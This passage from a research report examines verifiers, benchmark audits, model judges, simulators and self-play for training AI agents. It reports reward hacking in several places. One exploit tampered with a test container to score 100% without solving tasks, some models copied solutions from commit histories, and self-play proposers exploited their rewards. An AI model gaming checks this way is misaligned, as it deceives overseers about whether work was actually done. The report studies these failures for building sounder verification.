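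Many errors aren't random, though. In *reward hacking*, a model in training learns to exploit a flaw in the verifier instead of doing the task. If one wrong attempt in a hundred passes by using a trick, training makes the trick more common, and the false-acceptance rate rises above 1%. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an exploit that scored 100% on three agent benchmarks without solving a single task. The official verifiers ran their tests inside a container that the agent or its code could alter, and relied on the output.

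### A filter that prevented collapse

Pu and colleagues studied an earlier check, made when a new task enters training. Their self-play system works like the deduction problems of the Absolute Zero Reasoner. A 4-billion-parameter model both proposes and solves the problems, making 16 attempts at each. A filter decides which proposed programs enter the training pool. The strict filter runs each program twice and admits it only if both runs finish with the same output. With the filter off, the system admits any proposal it can read.

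They also varied the rewards. A grounded solver earns a reward for matching Python's output. If a solver is rewarded for agreement instead, and 12 of its 16 attempts give the same answer, each of the 12 earns 0.75, whether or not the answer matches Python's output. The proposer earns more when the solver fails. A grounded proposer's reward measures failure against Python's output, while an ungrounded proposer's measures it against the output that the proposer itself claimed.

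| Filter | Proposer | Solver's reward | Accuracy, Python task | Accuracy, twin task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Grounded | Grounded | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Grounded | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Ungrounded | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Grounded | Grounded | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Ungrounded | Grounded | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Grounded | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Ungrounded | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |
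| Before training | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |

With the filter on, the model learned the Python task under all three combinations of rewards, including one where neither reward used Python's output. With the filter off, accuracy was always below 0.01.

The two solvers failed for different reasons. A solver rewarded for agreement can earn full marks by giving the same wrong answer 16 times. Every attempt then gets the same reward, which leaves training no signal to correct the error. The grounded solver failed because the pool filled with programs that have no single right output, such as one that prints a set's items in an order that changes between runs.

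The twin task separates these causes. It uses an invented language that the model can't have seen in pretraining, with 15 operators and two whole-number variables. Every valid expression has exactly one answer. Without the filter, the solvers rewarded for agreement still got worse, so the reward caused the decline, not some quirk of Python. The grounded solvers performed about as well as they had at the start, because the language rules out ambiguous tasks. The gains with the filter on are less certain here than in Python, since the test had only 150 questions.

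Surprisingly, with the filter off and a solver rewarded for agreement, the Python model collapsed faster with the grounded proposer than with the ungrounded one. Pu and colleagues think this is because a grounded proposer writes clean, well-structured programs, for which 16 attempts are most likely to produce the same answer. The effect may not be general, since in the twin task the run with the grounded proposer ended higher than the run with the ungrounded one, at 0.38 compared with 0.18.

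Partial leaks were harder to notice. When the filter let through 5% of the tasks it should have rejected, the gap between the solver's reward and its real accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but test accuracy only fell from 0.674 to 0.668. Test accuracy was still 0.651 at a 20% leak and then 0.004 at 40%, so a lab that watched only test scores would have had little warning. Even with the strict filter, learning stalled late in training, when fewer than 1% of proposals entered the pool.

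The filter takes little compute because it only runs each program twice, which supports the view that compute can supply the checks. But passing the filter shows only that a task has a definite answer, not that the answer is correct. For example, a leap-day test would pass whether it required 28 February or 1 March.

### When checking is easier than solving

The *generation-verification gap* is the difference in difficulty between producing a solution and checking one. A standard example is finding a Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) uses this problem in its experiments. A program can check a proposed route by stepping through it, but finding one may take an enormous search. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that any verifier can be turned into a generator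 by proposing candidates and testing each one, so the gap is the compute the search takes. AlphaProof relies on the fact that compute can therefore produce solutions nobody had when the gap is large and the check is exact.

Verifying an answer can also be harder than generating one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) explains that generation gets easier as the number of right answers grows, because the solver needs only one of them. The verifier still has to handle all the borderline cases. For instance, it is easy to draw two networks with different structures, but it can be hard to tell whether two given networks have the same structure. Many agent tasks have a large number of right answers, such as the many ways to write a working date function.

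*Hard2Verify* (2025) offers some encouragement for using models as judges. When three models checked their own solutions to open-ended mathematics problems, they judged a larger share of the steps accurately than they had solved correctly. This is a low bar, because a model could match its solving accuracy by marking every step correct.

Writing a verifier also takes knowledge that running it does not. The leap-day test runs in under a second, but its author had to know which date was right and which details a programmer could choose freely. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *VerifierBench* that a solver needs only one valid solution, while a verifier has to accept all of them and reject everything else.

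### How often human-written tests are wrong

People often fail to build reliable verifiers too. SWE-bench Verified was meant to be a clean set of coding tasks. To create it, OpenAI had three experienced engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, covering 138 of the 500 that the company's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every problem they flagged. The review found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138.

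In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow and enforced details that the instruction left open. One task's tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name the instruction never mentioned, so a working solution with any other name failed. In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things the task didn't describe. One task described only one of the three bugs that a code change had fixed, but its tests checked all three.

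The audit covered tasks that models tended to fail, so 59.4% isn't the rate for the whole set. The faulty tasks it found number about 82, or 16% of the 500, and the 362 unaudited tasks may have faults as well. Zhang and colleagues cite a separate finding that 26 of the 500 had tests that accepted wrong fixes.

Flawed tests can also reward memorization. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the instruction didn't mention, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from the software's release notes.

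OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation after another audit. That audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong based on one person's audit of the full set, estimates that 15–24% of tasks are unsolvable as written. The best model passed 80.3% of the tasks, so if 30% are broken, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests that accept incomplete fixes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models also copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

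Models did much more of this second audit. An automated filter checked the instructions, tests and past attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Investigator agents then ran tests and examined the code, and a researcher made the final decision on each task. Separately, five engineers reviewed every flagged task.

The agents and the researcher judged 200 tasks broken, and the engineers judged 249 broken. They disagreed most about tests that let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents and the researcher did so in only 4.1%. So the agents were weakest at finding the flaws that let wrong attempts into training data. The engineers didn't review the 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag, so the audit can't show how many broken tasks the filter missed.

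Programmers wrote these tests to check particular changes to their own software. A week of work on a single verifier, as at Mechanize, may well produce better tests. But the audits show that three expert reviews per task weren't enough to repair tests written for another purpose.

### Verifiers written by models

Yang and colleagues hope for systems that people only have to start, with models handling both training and evaluation. *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) provides some evidence in that direction. Model-written tests ran nearly as much of the code as human-written ones and detected real bugs better, though they were unlikely to target the faulty code without information about the bug.

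In a broader test, Yin and colleagues gave 19 models the instructions and environments for 222 agent tasks and had them write verifiers. They ran the verifiers on 4,993 hidden cases, which included alternative valid solutions, ordinary mistakes and deliberate attacks. GPT-6 Astra did best in the shared framework. Its verifiers accepted 67.4% of valid solutions and rejected 94.6% of invalid ones. No model's verifiers accepted more than 70.2% of valid solutions, and the weakest model's accepted 21.1%.

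At those rates, if 2% of attempts were right, only about 20% of the attempts that Astra's verifiers accepted would be right, though the real share might be higher because the invalid cases were chosen to be difficult. If half the attempts were right, about 93% of the accepted ones would be right. Model-written verifiers may therefore be good enough for tasks of medium difficulty but much too weak for tasks that the model rarely solves.

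Most wrong rejections came from verifiers that rejected everything. On one banking task, Astra wrote a list of permitted operations but left out a harmless look-up that the instructions allowed, so its verifier rejected all nine valid solutions. A lab with no known solution to such a task can't distinguish it from one that is too hard.

More reasoning barely helped Astra write better verifiers. Yin and colleagues score verifiers by adding the two percentages and subtracting 100, so a verifier that always gives the same verdict scores zero. Raising Astra's reasoning effort from low to high changed its score by +0.5 points in one agent framework and by −1.3 in another. In the first framework, Astra used all 20 of its allowed test runs on 77 tasks at high effort, compared with 4 tasks at low effort. But the agents often tested their verifiers on solutions that shared the verifiers' mistaken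 assumptions.

Better design helped more. Zhang and colleagues kept the model fixed and varied the software around it. They measured the verifiers' agreement with the official verdicts by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On a customer-service benchmark, kappa ranged from 0.16 to 0.73 with existing agent frameworks and reached 0.79 with their own system, Veritas. Veritas adds a statement of what evidence the verifier will receive, nine principles for writing the verifier, and a searchable library of 19,603 rules from areas such as law, finance and airline operations. On Terminal-Bench, which was not used in designing Veritas, it scored only 0.47, though the best of the other frameworks scored 0.39.

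An automated loop produced part of Veritas. In each of 32 rounds, a model or a researcher proposed a change, and the loop kept it only if it improved agreement with official verdicts on a separate set of tasks. It kept four of the 32 changes. Compute improved the writing of verifiers here, but only because trusted verdicts already existed to measure the changes against.

Making a verifier reject fewer correct solutions can also make it accept more wrong ones. In *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026), the first drafts of model-written tests for 30 tasks wrongly rejected 68% of correct solutions from one model and 81% from another. Automatic refinement cut those rates by 34 and 32 percentage points but raised the false acceptance rates by 16.2 and 17.5 points. If only 2% of attempts were correct, accepting another 16% of the wrong ones would add about eight wrong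 attempts to the accepted set for every correct attempt.

Running model-written tests against a known solution catches some of their mistakes. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), a model wrote extra tests meant to block known exploits. Of the 105 tests with a clear result, 61.9% failed on the correct solution, which immediately showed that those tests were wrong. In another run, a judging model reported that the new tests had repaired seven of eight exploitable tasks, but running the code confirmed only one repair.

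*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes a more successful repair. Claude and GPT models looked for wrong fixes that passed existing tests, and the system turned confirmed cases into 493 new tests for 143 tasks. Each new test had to accept the original programmer's fix. Two people checked a sample of 15 supposedly wrong fixes, and one agreed with the models on 10 of them and the other on 12. The method is useful, but a lab that relied on it would still discard some good solutions.

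### More judges and more expensive judges

When no program can check whether an attempt is right, a lab can ask several models and take a vote. If two judges each accept 1% of wrong attempts and their mistakes are independent, both will accept only 0.01%. In the opening example, that would raise the share of accepted attempts that are right from 9% to 91%. A lab could then reach almost any level of reliability by using more compute.

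The judges' mistakes aren't independent, however. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority of 100 people. The number of independent judges that a panel is worth is roughly

effective judges = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was worth about 2.2. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise that above 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6.

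The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9.1% of cases. People may also disagree on some of those questions, but the judges still shared many errors where at least 80% of people gave the same answer. Having the judges reason step by step increased the correlation between them to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. More elaborate ways of counting the votes recovered at most 11% of the shortfall, even when they used the right answers to set the weights.

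Better models make fewer errors, but their errors are more correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. The three models averaged 92% accuracy, against 66% for five small open models that judged the pairs in the same way. But the correlation between their errors was 0.56, compared with 0.20 for the small models. A majority vote of the three was right 93.3% of the time, whereas it would have been right about 98% of the time if their errors had been independent.

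Adding the small models to a panel of six strong ones doubled the effective number of judges to 3.8, but the larger panel was still less accurate than the three strongest models alone. More votes can't reveal an error that all the judges make, so Hossain and colleagues recommend using about 100 examples with trusted answers to find out which errors a group of judges shares.

Rubrics have the same weakness when a model decides whether an attempt meets each condition. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared a specialised scoring model with general language models. All three larger, more expensive judges also gave a verdict on 83 of the scoring model's confident errors, and their median verdict matched the scoring model's wrong answer in 82 of those cases.

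Extra compute reduces errors when it is used for a more capable judge, but repeated votes and longer reasoning have done little to reduce the errors that judges share. The experiments behind these findings covered short classifications and comparisons of answers, so judges that can run code or inspect a database may share fewer errors.

### What a proof can settle

Compute has improved verification most in mathematics. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that writes proofs in ordinary language and a second model trained to find faults in them. Another check tests whether the reported faults are real. This uses the generation-verification gap again, because confirming that step seven divides by zero is easier than noticing it in a long proof. DeepSeek then used more verification compute to label increasingly hard-to-check proofs without human annotation, and trained the verifier on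 those labels. The system reached gold-medal scores on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. This work is the best evidence that compute can improve a verifier as well as a solver, though it comes from a subject where people largely agree on what counts as a valid proof.

Lean checks every step of a formal proof, so the false-acceptance rate is practically zero however many attempts a lab runs. The same method can prove that a program meets a written specification, which rules out code that handles one leap day and breaks on the others. But somebody has to write the specification, and the proof doesn't show that they chose the right one. Lean could prove that a date function always turns 29 February into 28 February in an ordinary year, but if the specification said 1 March, it could just as well prove that a different function met it.

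## Whether synthetic tasks prepare agents for real work

A perfect verifier can confirm that an agent solved a task, but not that the task resembles work people need done. An agent could pass thousands of correctly scored tasks and still be of little use in an office. Sceptics expect training on synthetic tasks to have this result, because a simulated office can only contain what its builder, whether a person or a model, has learned about offices.

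### A circular problem

Transformer describes the sceptics' strongest argument as a catch-22. Today's models can't generate data that captures messy workplaces, and they won't be able to until they have trained on such data. Extra compute doesn't obviously help, because a model that generates a million simulated offices may leave the same things out of all of them.

In the generated veterinary clinic described earlier, the task was to move a dog's vaccination to Thursday. Receptionists at a real clinic might never book a nervous dog straight after a cat, and might know that one vet usually leaves early on Thursdays. If nobody has written this down, a model-written clinic won't include it, and the check will accept any free Thursday slot.

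*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) divides mismatches between simulated and real tasks into four kinds: what the agent observes, what it can do, how the world responds, and what counts as success. In the clinic, the real notes may be half-finished, some changes may require a phone call, the owner may not turn up, and the practice cares whether the owner comes back next year.

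The sceptics also cite a case study of self-driving cars by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. According to Transformer's account, self-driving followed a path similar to AlphaZero's self-play but took decades instead of hours, because safety and practical constraints slowed each round of learning.

This comparison fits some agents much better than others. A coding agent can break thousands of containers without hurting anyone, so safety hardly limits how much it can practice. An agent that emails customers or runs laboratory equipment is more like a car. The catch-22 also depends on rough simulations being of little use, but a model might learn most of a job from one and need only a little real data to correct what it learned. Researchers have started to test this.

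### Realistic and unrealistic bugs

In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) studied a 7-billion-parameter model that damages short, correct programs and then repairs them. Tests confirm that the damaged program fails and the repaired one passes, but they don't show whether anyone would make that mistake. The model attempts each repair four times, and a bug earns the full reward if one, two or three attempts succeed, whether or not the bug is realistic.

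Choi and colleagues tested the result on 127 new programming tasks, each with bugs from four sources. For the first, annotators put small, realistic mistakes into correct programs. For the second, people edited programs that a language model had already got wrong. The other two sources were unedited mistakes that two models, Qwen-7B and gpt-oss-20b, made while trying to solve the tasks. Qwen-7B is also the model that Choi and colleagues trained.

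Ordinary self-play helped at first, but later in training the model got worse at repairing realistic bugs, especially those that people had written or edited. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues "anchored" the training to 900 reference bugs, drawn equally from the four sources but from different tasks. They mixed these bugs into the repair practice and gave the model a small bonus for creating bugs that resembled them. The table shows the percentage of bugs each version repaired:

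| Training | Human-written | Human-edited | Qwen-7B's mistakes | gpt-oss-20b's mistakes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3 | 30.8 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 25.8 |
| Ordinary self-play | 63.7 | 31.5 | 8.7 | 12.6 | 29.1 |
| Anchored self-play | 65.0 | 37.0 | 21.3 | 21.3 | 36.1 |

Anchoring raised the average by seven points, but most of that gain was on the models' mistakes. On human-written bugs the gain was 1.3 points, or fewer than two of the 127 programs, which could easily be chance. On those bugs, ordinary self-play still did better than no training. The table may understate the late decline, because Choi and colleagues used separate tasks to choose which checkpoint of each model to test. In another of their tables, ordinary self-play scores only 31.7% on human-written bugs, which doesn't match the main results, so the size of the decline is uncertain.

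On human-written bugs, a different starting model scored 51.6% before training, 50.8% after ordinary self-play, and 58.3% after anchored self-play. This is better evidence that anchoring can help with human mistakes.

However, the reference bugs didn't have to come from people. With only model-made references, the main model repaired 65.4% of the human-written bugs, about the same as with the mixed set. With only human-written references, it repaired 67.5%. The model-made references were failed attempts to solve a task, which a lab can collect using only compute. Whether a bug arose from a real attempt to write the program may matter more than whether a person wrote it. Choi and colleagues also saw gains with as few as 50 references. But people had chosen what the mixed set should resemble, and all the programs were single Python functions that already had tests.

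### Questions drawn from documents

*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) grounded self-play in 20,000 documents about mathematics and general subjects. The proposer reads a passage and writes a question whose answer comes from the text. The solver must answer without seeing the passage, so the proposer can ask about things the model doesn't already know. Given a passage about the sizes and distances of the Sun and Moon, the proposer asked for the Moon's diameter early in training. Later, it invented a planet with perfect solar eclipses and asked how far away its star was.

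A 4-billion-parameter model averaged 35.8% on mathematics and general reasoning tests before training. It averaged 39.5% after training with R-Zero, a self-play system that uses no documents, and 44.9% after training with SPICE. With three other starting models, SPICE scored 2.4 to 4.9 points higher than R-Zero.

SPICE and R-Zero also reward their proposers differently. When Liu and colleagues gave SPICE a reward like R-Zero's, it scored 43.6%, so the documents probably account for about four of the 5.4 points between them. In a more direct comparison, SPICE scored 43.9% with documents and 40.7% without them.

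The subject of the documents affected what the model learned:

| Documents | Mathematics tests | General reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics only | 53.4% | 29.8% |
| General subjects only | 44.4% | 37.0% |
| Both | 50.6% | 35.0% |

R-Zero, which uses self-play without any documents, averages 29.9% on the same general tests, so training on mathematics documents gave the model no advantage over R-Zero in general reasoning. This result supports the sceptics' view that a model needs material from each field it will work in, though it comes from one small model and exam questions rather than agent tasks. A passage about eclipses also contains the facts needed to check an answer, while a clinic's records may not show which appointment would have been best.

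### Practice inside a language model

Records can also teach a model to imitate the environment. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes DreamGym, which replaces a website with a language model that simulates it. When the agent clicks a button, the simulator reasons about what would happen and writes a short description of the next page. It also decides whether the agent has completed the task. The simulator learned from records of agents using the original environment, and it looks up similar records while it runs.

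Chen and colleagues argue that practice doesn't have to be perfectly realistic, as long as it is varied and actions have the right kind of consequences. They tested this on WebArena, a benchmark that runs working copies of websites, where agents trained in simulation did over 30% better than the alternatives they compared. In environments where ordinary reinforcement learning was practical, simulated practice matched its results without any new interaction with the original environment. Agents trained first in simulation and then in the original environment did over 40% better than agents trained only in the original, while using less than 10% as much data from it.

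This is a clear case of partial replacement, since compute and old recordings replaced most of the new interaction. But the "real" environments were benchmarks, and the simulator had learned from recordings of that kind of environment. The results don't show that the simulator could imitate a workplace nobody had recorded.

The number of recorded trajectories a simulator needs depends on how open-ended the environment is. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such simulators, cites one study in which accuracy stopped improving at about 20,000 trajectories for two simple text worlds. Accuracy was still improving at 70,000 for a simulated shop and at 160,000 for a collection of software tools. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes simulators trained on more than 10 million trajectories from terminals, phones, search engines and other software. Imitating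 a wide range of software has taken far more data than the few hundred examples that may be enough to steer a bug generator.

Small errors in simulators also add up. In simple text worlds, simulators predict about 99% of single steps correctly, but if errors were independent, only about 61% of 50-step attempts would contain no errors. Some errors are harmless, but a predicted shop page can look almost identical to the real one and lack only the product the agent was supposed to buy. Li and colleagues also describe "hallucination drift", in which the agent reaches situations missing from the recordings and the simulator's outputs stop matching any real environment.

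Even so, simulated practice sometimes works better than practice in the real environment. Li and colleagues cite such a result on OfficeBench, a set of office tasks, and suggest that the simulator gave more consistent feedback. The Qwen Team also reports larger gains with simulation than from training in real environments alone. One reason may be that they can tell the simulator to produce rare problems, such as a disk that fills up halfway through an installation. Somebody still has to know which problems are worth practising. *EnvSimBench* (2026), which measures how well models reproduce specified behaviour, cautions that environments with implicit rules need separate testing. The clinic's unwritten habits are rules of this kind.

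In their survey, Li and colleagues find the widest gap between simulation and reality in simulated users. In one study, agents' success rate dropped sharply when a model trained on 384,000 real conversations replaced GPT-4o as the simulated user, apparently because GPT-4o had been too cooperative. Training with simulated users can still help. In another study the survey covers, it let a mid-sized open model outperform proprietary ones, and tests with real people confirmed the result.

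### Three kinds of grounding

The word "grounding" covers inputs with very different costs, and compute can replace some of them more easily than others.

| Kind of grounding | Examples | Main cost of another attempt |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed collection | Documents, code, recorded trajectories | Compute |
| A running program | Python, Lean, a software container | Compute |
| Continuing contact | Customers, colleagues, laboratory experiments | People's time, waiting and the risk of harm |

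*A fixed collection* costs money once, and a lab can then generate any number of tasks from it. In the experiments on bugs and exam questions, modest collections of 900 bugs and 20,000 documents made a clear difference. The experiments used compute to get more out of each item, but removing the documents from SPICE lowered its scores. The collection also has to cover the right subject, and for much office work nobody has made one.

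Compute comes closest to supplying *a running program*, since models can now write simple apps. DreamGym didn't run the program at all during training. For programming tasks, a container also avoids much of the realism problem. An agent that repairs a date library in a container is working on the actual library, so at least the code behaves as it would at work, whereas a generated clinic only resembles a real one.

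*Continuing contact* uses up resources, such as people's time, with every attempt. If an agent made 64 attempts at each of 1,000 customer-service tasks, and each attempt took ten minutes of a real customer's time, the total would be almost 10,700 hours, and no customer would put up with the same conversation 64 times. Some results also take a long time that can't be shortened. Transformer gives the example of an AI that might have to wait 60 years to learn which medicines slow ageing.

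Simulated users can replace some of this contact, but the studies here don't establish how much an agent would still need. It might need only a little if real contact just had to correct a good simulation. That seems plausible for booking appointments, where mistakes show up quickly, but much less so for running a company. A later section covers the separate dispute over how fast a lab could gather such data.

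### An experiment that would settle more of it

Researchers could adapt the test suggested earlier for expert tasks, in which copies of a strong model train with equal compute, to this question. One copy would practise only on tasks models had written from public material, and another on tasks derived from real work at a range of organisations. The compute for writing and screening tasks would count towards each copy's total, and the researchers would record the hours people spent. Both copies would then do new work from organisations that supplied none of the training data, and professionals in each field would judge the results without knowing which copy had produced them.

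Keeping the training and test organisations separate matters a great deal. Explorer-Zero's comparison with human-written tasks did not separate them. Wei and colleagues came closer to the right design when they found that self-made bugs did better than human-written tasks in the same containers. But they tested on public software issues, and software has plenty of real code to start from and tests to check against.

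Comparing two copies would show which set of tasks was better at one level of compute. To test whether compute can replace real tasks, the researchers would need to compare several mixtures, for example with 0, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 real tasks, and repeat the comparison with more compute. If the copy trained on no real tasks caught up as compute grew, that would be strong evidence that compute can replace them. If it stayed equally far behind, the sceptics would be right about that kind of work. The results could differ by field, for example with no gap in software and a large one in customer service.

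The test would have to be fairly large. With 500 test tasks and a success rate near one half, each score would be uncertain by about 4.4 points either way, which is more than several of the differences in this section. Barber and Denain's interviewees reported costs of $200 to $2,000 per task, so 500 tasks would cost between $100,000 and $1 million, plus the professionals' time for judging. The largest labs already spend far more than that on training data.

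## Whether a closed loop keeps improving as compute grows

In a closed loop, a model and a fixed checker supply all the new tasks and answers. Compute can replace every other input only if the agent keeps improving as a lab adds compute to this loop. AlphaZero did roughly this in chess. Language models in self-play have mostly improved for a while and then levelled off, and in several experiments they later got worse. Researchers disagree about whether these plateaus are a limit of closed loops or a fault in how people have built them so far.

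### One attempt or many

The Absolute Zero Reasoner's gains in mathematics may have come partly from skills the model already had. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) tested this in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* using *pass@k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

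Suppose a test has only two problems, and training changes a model's success rates like this:

| | Problem A | Problem B | pass@1 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 93% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model scores almost three times as high on a single attempt, but it can no longer solve problem B at all. Training has only concentrated the model on answers it could already find. If self-play always worked this way, it could never solve problems beyond those the starting model occasionally solves, and further compute would be wasted.

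Chae and colleagues compared the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of the Absolute Zero Reasoner with their starting models on two sets of programming problems and a mathematics competition, the AIME. The trained models did better than the starting models with few attempts but worse with many. The drop at many attempts wasn't statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that self-play made the models lose abilities, and it gives no sign that they gained any. On the AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, some of the starting models' successes that came only after many attempts may have been lucky guesses.

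Chae and colleagues also argue mathematically that the starting model limits the loop. This kind of training only raises or lowers the probability of the model's own answers, so if the starting model has zero probability of answering a question correctly, the trained model will too. They list some ways around this limit, such as outside data, deliberate exploration, or a different starting model with new tools.

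In principle, though, a language model gives any text at least a tiny probability, so the strict version of the argument rarely applies. For very unlikely answers, the argument is that one update can raise the probability only by a limited factor, so it stays negligible. But small increases can compound. If the probability rose 10% per update, it would be about 1.6 million times higher after 150 updates. The argument also treats each question separately, while the point of self-play is that practice on easier questions might help with a harder one.

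### Why R-Zero's gains fade

In R-Zero, the document-free self-play system that SPICE outperformed, the solver attempts each question several times. The system treats the most common answer as correct, rather than using Python or Lean to determine the right one. The proposer gets the highest reward when about half of the attempts give that answer. To encourage variety, the system penalizes the proposer for questions worded like others in the same batch.

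Li, He and colleagues (2026) found in *R-Diverse* that R-Zero's early gains later shrank. R-Zero raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average mathematics score from 42.6 to 49.1 in three rounds, but by the fifth round it had fallen to 42.9. An 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 49.2 to 54.7, then fell to 53.1.

Their explanation is that the questions only look varied. The penalty covers one batch at a time, so the proposer can repeat questions from earlier rounds. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, classed 71% of R-Zero's new questions as repeats of earlier ones, and the share later rose to 84%. The penalty also compares wording instead of the skills a question requires, even though a question about chickens and rabbits may need the same calculation as one about cars and their wheels.

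Li and colleagues' own system, R-Diverse, stores questions from all previous rounds. A second model turns each question into a short program, and the system penalises the proposer if the program resembles earlier ones. The solver also retrains on some of the earlier questions. After five rounds, the 4-billion-parameter model reached 52.6 and was still improving. Without the memory, it reached 49.6.

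R-Diverse still uses the majority vote to label answers, so wrong labels alone can't explain why R-Zero had declined by round five. Repetition seems to have caused much of the decline, and extra compute made it worse. But the five rounds included only 75 training steps for the solver, and the judge still classed 53% of R-Diverse's questions as repeats at the end.

### Measuring what a new round adds

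Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran six self-training methods, including STaR, the Absolute Zero Reasoner, R-Zero and R-Diverse, for 15 rounds on the same 4-billion-parameter model. All six runs improved, levelled off and then declined, so R-Diverse seems to have delayed the decline without preventing it.

To find out why, they measured how much new material each round contained. They trained a small language model on the questions and answers from the previous round, and then measured how badly it predicted the text of the new round:

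learnable information gain = average prediction error on the new round − average prediction error on the previous round

If the error is 1.2 on the old text and 1.5 on the new, the gain is 0.3. If the new round only repeats the old one, the gain is about zero.

In a run based on R-Zero, the gain reached zero in round 3. Accuracy peaked one round later and began its main decline in round 9. Wang and colleagues gave the model eight attempts at each of 500 test problems at several points in the run:

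| Round | pass@1 | pass@8 | Different correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.70 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.64 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.41 |

This is a worse outcome than Chae and colleagues found, because the model ended up weaker even on a single attempt. Part of the decline may come from the marking, which accepted only answers that matched the reference exactly. A model that started writing its answers differently would lose marks for correct ones.

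In all six runs, the gain fell below a tenth of its first value one to four rounds before accuracy peaked, so Wang and colleagues could use it to decide when to stop. Stopping once the gain had stayed low for two rounds gave an average accuracy of 46.3%, compared with 39.0% without the rule. They also built a system that stops this way and concentrates on the newest material in each round. Its average mathematics score rose from 53.6 to 55.7 when they added selected outside problems after it had stopped, so the model could still learn even though the loop no longer gave it much to learn from.

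The measure detects repetition better than it detects useful material. A round of random characters would be very hard for the small model to predict, so it would score a large gain, even though nobody could learn anything from it.

### Self-play with a guide

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a loop can keep improving for longer. The paper attributes plateaus to proposers that exploit their reward. If the reward depends only on the solver's pass rate, the proposer eventually learns to write problems that are difficult for pointless reasons.

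They gave self-play a fixed goal, which was to prove as many as possible of 3,323 mathematical statements in Lean. Most of the statements were machine translations of an existing collection of problems, from school to undergraduate level. Three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, which already had extensive training in Lean, took on different jobs:

1. The solver attempts every target statement eight times per round.
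2. For each target that the solver has never proved, the proposer writes a related but easier statement, and the solver attempts that eight times as well.
3. The guide scores how relevant the easier statement is to the target and how clearly the proposer has put it.

The proposer's reward multiplies two scores:

proposer reward = difficulty score × guide score

The difficulty score is 1 minus the pass rate, but it is zero if every attempt fails or if the statement is among the easiest 30% of the round. For example, if the solver proves a statement in a quarter of its attempts, the difficulty score is 0.75. Multiplying that by a guide score of 0.9 gives a reward of 0.675. If the statement is convoluted and the guide scores it 0.2, the reward is 0.15.

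For comparison, Bailey and colleagues trained the solver on the targets alone with ordinary reinforcement learning, and that run never solved 1,346 of them. Guided self-play passed the projected limit of ordinary training in fewer than 80 rounds and eventually solved almost 10% of those 1,346. It made about twice as many attempts, though, which may explain some of the extra solutions. After about 200 rounds, it had solved more targets than a model with 671 billion parameters solves with four attempts per target. By then the smaller model had made around 1,600 attempts at each target, so this doesn't mean it had become the better prover.

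Guided self-play also outperformed a more important baseline, which is to keep sampling attempts from the unchanged starting model (the pass@k test with a very large k). So, at least in formal mathematics, self-play can do more than concentrate a model on answers it would have found anyway.

### How far the guided loop can go

To estimate where the improvement would end, Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of targets solved so far:

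share solved = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)ᴮ)

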